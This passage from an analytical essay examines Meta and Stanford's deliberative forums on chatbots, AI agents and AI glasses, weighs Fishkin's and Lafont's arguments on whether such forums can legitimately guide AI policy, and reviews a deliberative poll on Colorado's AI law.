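The difference-in-differences table covers only the 36 proposals, and Chang and colleagues give no control-group figures for this question, so the rise is only a before-and-after change. In the American data, such changes usually lost their significance once they were compared with the control group. A gain of under five points could easily lose its significance too. The Spanish gain of almost nine is more likely to remain significant, but until someone publishes the control group's answers, there is no good reason to credit the forum with any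 of it.

Participants also grew more critical of chatbots in some respects. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

### Opinions that stayed the same

Most of the 144 comparisons show no detectable effect. These are not failures, because people sometimes hear the arguments and keep their original opinion. Americans rated the proposal to limit chatbots to friendly companionship at 7.50 before the forum and 7.55 after it. An ordinary poll could have measured the first rating, but could not have shown that people would hold the same opinion after a weekend of hearing objections. Chang and colleagues rightly count such answers as considered judgments.

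Stability is weaker evidence of deliberation than change, however, because a participant who ignored every argument would also give the same answer twice. An average can also stay steady while participants move in opposite directions. The American control group ended at 7.30 on the companionship proposal, on the same side as the participants by a wide margin, so a cheap survey would have given Meta much the same advice, but with less reason to trust it.

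### Agents in October 2024 and November 2025

The October 2024 forum moved from chatbots to agents, and from Europe and the Americas to five countries in Africa and Asia. In their 2025 report on it, Chang and colleagues again treat each country as a separate deliberation. The control groups had 1,033 people in total. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the views on its nineteen proposals. Participants wanted agents to be open about the tasks they complete, to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when responding to emotional cues. They were less comfortable with an agent that acts on its own without making this clear. They also found an agent's help with a real-life relationship more acceptable if the other person knew about it.

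The published accounts differ on how much participants' support for agent memory depended on safeguards. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations "as long as" transparency and user controls are in place. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, they supported such agents "especially if" these protections exist. Meta's wording makes the protections a condition of support, while the lab's implies that many people would accept memory without them. CDDRL adds that participants preferred to make active choices about what an agent remembers, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once, which matters more for product design. Meta concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports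 "a vision for personalized AI". That is fair but incomplete, because a company could build personalised AI with memory on by default, which participants liked less.

In November 2025, participants in India and the United States considered which jobs to give an agent. They favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or left them in control. Stanford CDDRL gives the example of an agent that needs the user's approval before it finalises an action. Participants also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives percentages, so readers can't tell how many participants held each view.

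### What recurs and what varies

Support for consent, disclosure and user control appeared in all three forums, across nine countries and two kinds of technology. This is the most secure conclusion because it doesn't depend on any single sample or control group.

Control over these systems is also fairly easy to agree to. Many of the 2023 proposals came in pairs, one with a safeguard and one without, and the wording mentioned no drawback to the safeguard. The options for bot notices, however, differed in how much they would interrupt users, and participants backed away from the most protective one. They might do the same with agents. Approving a large bank transfer is little trouble, but an agent that needs permission for every step of booking a trip saves hardly any time. The forums show that people want control, but provide much less evidence of how much inconvenience they would accept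 to have it.

Countries differed most over personal data. After the October 2023 forum, 65.0% of Brazilian participants and 58.5% of Spanish participants would let a chatbot use someone's online activity to personalise its replies, compared with 43.4% of Americans and 32.1% of Germans. If the user gave permission, support rose to 83.2% in Brazil but only 58.4% in Germany. Deliberation did little to narrow these gaps, but it brought Brazil and Spain closer on whether chatbots should draw on international organisations' perspectives even when these conflict with local ones. Support for this fell from 7.49 to 6.77 in Brazil and rose from 5.97 to 6.28 in Spain.

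Differences between the forums are harder to interpret because the countries, the technology and the proposals all changed. For instance, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI rose in 2023, by ten points in Spain and by less elsewhere, but fell in the 2024 forum. That could reflect the different countries, another year's experience of AI or the briefing.

Views on personalisation also differed between 2023 and the two later forums, but the November 2025 results suggest that they are compatible. In 2023, majorities in all four countries wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised responses that do not rely on personal data. Participants in both later forums preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. In November 2025, participants wanted agents to ask users about their norms instead of guessing from their location or language, which an agent can do while collecting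 only the data that users choose to give.

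## Whether these forums can legitimately guide AI policy

Participants in these forums mostly wanted to know what a chatbot or agent was doing and to have some control over it. A company or a legislature might still ask why it should care what a few hundred strangers concluded over a weekend. Fishkin developed an answer for governments long before anyone held a forum on AI.

### Fishkin's argument

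The argument has four steps:

1. Before it deliberates, a good random sample holds the same mix of opinions as the public.
2. If its members then deliberate under good conditions, their later opinions show what the public would think under those conditions.
3. Society has to settle on one policy, and in a democracy the majority's view should normally prevail.
4. When the majority changes after people have thought about an issue, the later majority has the better claim to be heeded.

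To show why the later opinion should count for more, Fishkin imagines a jury that votes before and after the trial. Nobody would want the first vote to decide the verdict. He also gives a real example from Japan, where the government was considering in 2011 whether to replace the state pension, funded by current workers, with personal investment funds. Support for the funds fell from 69% to 29% in a deliberative poll, and Fishkin thinks this was because participants realised that they would carry the investment risk themselves. The government eventually followed the same logic, though he doesn't show that the poll was the reason.

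Fishkin thinks that without deliberative polls, policymakers must choose between listening to the public when it isn't thinking and not listening at all. That is a good argument for preferring a deliberative poll to an ordinary one. But policymakers also learn what people want from elections, public hearings, unions and campaign groups, and the argument doesn't show that a deliberative poll should outweigh these. Even if policymakers should heed a poll's results, that doesn't give its participants the right to decide policy.

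### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues against giving mini-publics the power to make binding decisions. She considers two reasons why people who did not take part might defer to those who did, and rejects both.

One argument for letting these forums guide AI policy is that the participants are better informed. But if knowledge is what matters, there is no reason to insist on a cross-section of the public. Experts would know more, and it might help to add some foreigners or exclude citizens with a bias. The same reasoning would count against letting an uninformed public vote in elections.

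The other reason is that the participants are like everyone else, so other citizens would probably have reached the same conclusion. Lafont replies that a sample can resemble the public as a whole without its majority resembling any particular citizen. For example, after the October 2023 forum, about 37% of participants in each country thought informed adults should be free to use a chatbot for romance. A woman who shares this view has no reason to assume that a weekend of discussion would have changed her mind, since these participants heard the same arguments as the others and still held it. She could study the arguments to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgment and not the forum's.

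Deliberation also makes the participants less like the public. Fishkin has written that few people outside a deliberative poll share the informed opinions that form inside it, because the rest of the population remains inattentive. Lafont answers that "this is precisely the problem," because participants have a weaker claim to speak for people whose views haven't changed the more their own views change.

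Lafont thinks such shortcuts are fragile too. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens should oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit anger over a single horrific crime. Lafont points out that European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have firmly made up their minds against it. A well-informed sentencing commission, by contrast, would leave the rest of the public as easy to stir up as before.

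Fishkin replies that the gap between participants and public is "precisely the solution", since he set out to remedy the public's inattention. He also doesn't think the public has to defer blindly. The Japanese participants changed their minds for a reason anyone could understand, and people who stayed at home can see somebody argue their side and learn why it lost. Individuals can keep their own views, but the government still has to choose a pension system. Fishkin also denies that Lafont has a better way to include everyone. She relies on citizens' right to challenge laws in court, which very few will ever use, whereas Deliberation Day would pay the whole electorate to take part.

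None of this gives the woman in the example a reason to change her mind. It does support the more modest conclusion that officials who must choose a policy may give considered judgments extra weight if they explain the reasons to everyone else and voters can remove them from office. Lafont could accept much of this. She grants that a good deliberative poll shows what an informed majority would think, and she wants minorities to use such results to challenge the current majority. She objects to mini-publics whose decisions take effect without anyone else's approval. In many of Fishkin's examples, the forum has less power than that. In Mongolia, a deliberative poll recommended constitutional changes, and the country later adopted some of them.

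People may be more willing to defer than Lafont thinks they should be. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, found in three American cases, none of them about AI, that people were willing to accept the outcomes of deliberative bodies. This willingness makes such bodies easier to use, but people can accept a decision that nobody had the authority to make.

### What the five conditions leave open

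Even if the ten people discussing whether a chatbot may remember past conversations met all five conditions, they would answer only the questions on the survey. If the organisers never asked whether the company may train its next model on those conversations, the forum would produce no result on that question even if someone raised it, because the final questionnaire would have nowhere to record the group's views. Substantive balance doesn't solve this, because it concerns the arguments about a proposal and not the choice of proposals.

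The conditions also don't define the population a forum should represent. Diversity requires participants to represent the major positions held by the public, so someone must first decide who belongs to that public. A company may consult people in four countries and then apply one set of rules for its chatbot in a hundred. The rules also affect people who never use the chatbot, such as a man whose sister tells it about his divorce.

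Finally, a sponsor can ignore the participants' conclusions without violating any of the five conditions. When an elected government disregards a deliberative poll, the opposition can make an issue of it at the next election. A company that does the same risks some bad publicity and perhaps the loss of a few customers.

### Meta as sponsor

The case for company forums is strongest when they are compared with how companies would decide without them. Democracy Technologies quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, on the need to involve people while companies are still developing the limits within which AI systems operate. In Stanford CDDRL's announcement of the October 2023 results, Fishkin said that the forum had revealed the public's considered judgments about what people should and should not be able to use AI for. The participants seem to have approved as well, since the Behavioural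 Insights Team reports that they wanted technology companies to keep holding such events.

Without a forum, product managers would decide among themselves how much a chatbot remembers, perhaps after some market research. Consulting an informed group of outsiders is an improvement, even if nobody has to follow its advice.

Some descriptions overstate the forums' role in decisions. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions", and Stanford CDDRL describes the November 2025 forum on agents as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions". Meta's current overview says only that the results "inform" its products and policies, which is more accurate because Meta sets the criteria for topics, receives the results and decides what to do with them. The overview doesn't say who chose Brazil, Germany, Spain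 and the United States for the October 2023 forum, although that choice determined whose opinions the forum would measure.

Aviv Ovadya, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote about Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality in WIRED in July 2023, soon after Meta published the results. In the passage included in the Center's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI* (2023), he calls the process ambitious and near-global, but puts "democratic" in quotation marks. The quotation marks are still appropriate, because participants advise a company whose managers they cannot remove.

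In *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr (2024) examine what Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each wanted from the deliberative projects they commissioned, how the projects worked and what resulted. The results are hardest to find out for Meta.

Meta's best example is again the forum on virtual reality. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist to people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. Mute assist is a form of automatic speech detection for public virtual worlds. If Meta is right, the forum changed a product, but outsiders have only Meta's statement as evidence. Offering the tool to creators is also a smaller step than requiring it in every public world.

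Meta's overview, updated in March 2026, doesn't name any change to a chatbot or an agent. Meta explains that forums often deal with long-term questions and can influence many decisions over time. That is plausible, but such influence is almost impossible to check. If Meta gave its chatbot a new way to delete memories tomorrow, outsiders couldn't tell whether the forum, a competitor or a privacy lawyer had prompted the change. Meta could name the decision at stake before each forum and afterwards explain what it did about each proposal and why. Participants would then know when Meta had ignored the results, though it still wouldn't be bound by them.

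### Who should make the rules for AI glasses

In November 2025 Meta and the lab held a separate forum on wearable AI, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 550 participants, 300 in the United States and 250 in India, while the lab's reports give 319 and 261. The organisers asked participants who should decide how people may use the glasses. The table shows the percentage in favour of each answer for public places, before and after deliberation.

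| Who should decide | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves, based on social norms | 59.2 → 67.9 | 73.3 → 71.4 |
| Governments | 31.6 → 38.9 | 64.9 → 74.1 |
| Companies | 22.7 → 23.9 | 57.6 → 53.3 |
| The AI assistant on the glasses | 21.5 → 19.6 | 62.4 → 50.0 |
| Nobody, as there should be no rules | 35.8 → 24.3 | 42.2 → 37.0 |

The American answers show little support for Meta writing the rules itself, but they aren't a mandate for government either. Support for government rules rose by seven points, but the average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25 out of 10, which could be chance. For workplaces and schools, about 80% in both countries wanted the institution to decide.

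Participants rated each option separately, so their answers don't show how they would divide authority. At least 45% of the Indian participants must have wanted both governments and individuals to decide. In the United States, two-thirds wanted people to decide for themselves, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also found that 64.5% opposed having no rules. They may have wanted social norms to guide people's decisions, or they may have wanted rules but not trusted any of the listed options to set them. The lab also surveyed control groups but reports only how their opinions compared with participants' at the start, so its figures cannot show how much of any change came from deliberating.

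Fishkin's argument fails at its first step for India, because the participants did not represent the general population, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says they did. Among them, 63% lived in cities, 62% were men and 45% were graduates, and all of them deliberated in Hindi. Most Indians live in the countryside, and hundreds of millions speak other languages. The participants' preference for government rules is therefore evidence about a fairly educated, urban group of Hindi speakers.

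The Indian participants also had doubts about the process. Just over half agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% of the Americans. Some may have been thinking of its efforts to get the group to consider opposing arguments, since most participants recognised that it did this.

Neither of the lab's reports mentions facial recognition, which within months was at the centre of a public dispute over Meta's glasses. In April 2026 the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026) and 74 other organisations wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's reported plan for a feature, internally called "Name Tag", that would identify people the wearer looks at. They argued that opt-outs and design changes could not make it safe, because a wearer cannot get consent from everyone in sight. The forum's organisers could have foreseen the issue, because in 2024 Harvard students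 had used Meta's glasses with a commercial facial recognition tool to identify strangers on the Boston subway.

The forum's most popular principle, user control, does little to protect bystanders. After deliberation, 85.5% of the Americans and 81.2% of the Indians wanted glasses to capture only what the wearer tells them to. A stalker who tells his glasses to identify a woman on a train would satisfy that principle. Participants did worry about bystanders, and one said that constant processing "disrespect[s] other people that may not want to be captured". But the survey's list of possible decision-makers did not separately include the people whom the glasses record.

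Meta's criteria for topics make such omissions more likely. Meta considers a topic suitable if it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". This keeps a forum from becoming a focus group, but it also steers participants away from specific decisions, such as whether to release Name Tag, where a clear answer would be hardest for the company to ignore. Meta says it briefs its wearables teams on the results, but it could do so conscientiously and still release Name Tag without contradicting the forum's main findings.

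### The poll on Colorado's AI law

When a deliberative poll concerns legislation, elected officials can act on the results and answer to voters for what they do. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on Colorado's 2024 AI law, which regulated algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people took part across the United States and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use it.

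Only 52 participants came from Colorado, the state whose law was under discussion. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question, compared with seven for the national sample. A Colorado legislator could therefore have learned something only from a lopsided result.

The law the participants discussed never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it to June 2026, and a work group began negotiating changes in the same month as the poll. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* describes the group's members as organisations representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, technology users and companies. They agreed unanimously on a proposal, which Governor Jared Polis backed. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed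 and replaced the law on 14 May 2026.

The replacement law is weaker in several respects. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination law. After an adverse decision, people can still correct false information about themselves and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider the decision. But EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems and leaves all enforcement to the attorney general. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* explains that the work group had proposed human review only where "commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 law seemed to allow unlimited appeals.

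Government Technology doesn't mention the poll in its account of the proposal. A legislator may have read the results without saying so, but there is no evidence that the poll influenced the new law. Unlike the poll's participants, the organisations in the work group could bargain over the law's content and withhold their agreement.

Business groups were still pressing for changes in October 2026, when the attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules for the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. The lab could submit its poll to the same office, but the office would be free to give the considered judgments of 52 Coloradans no more weight than any other comment.
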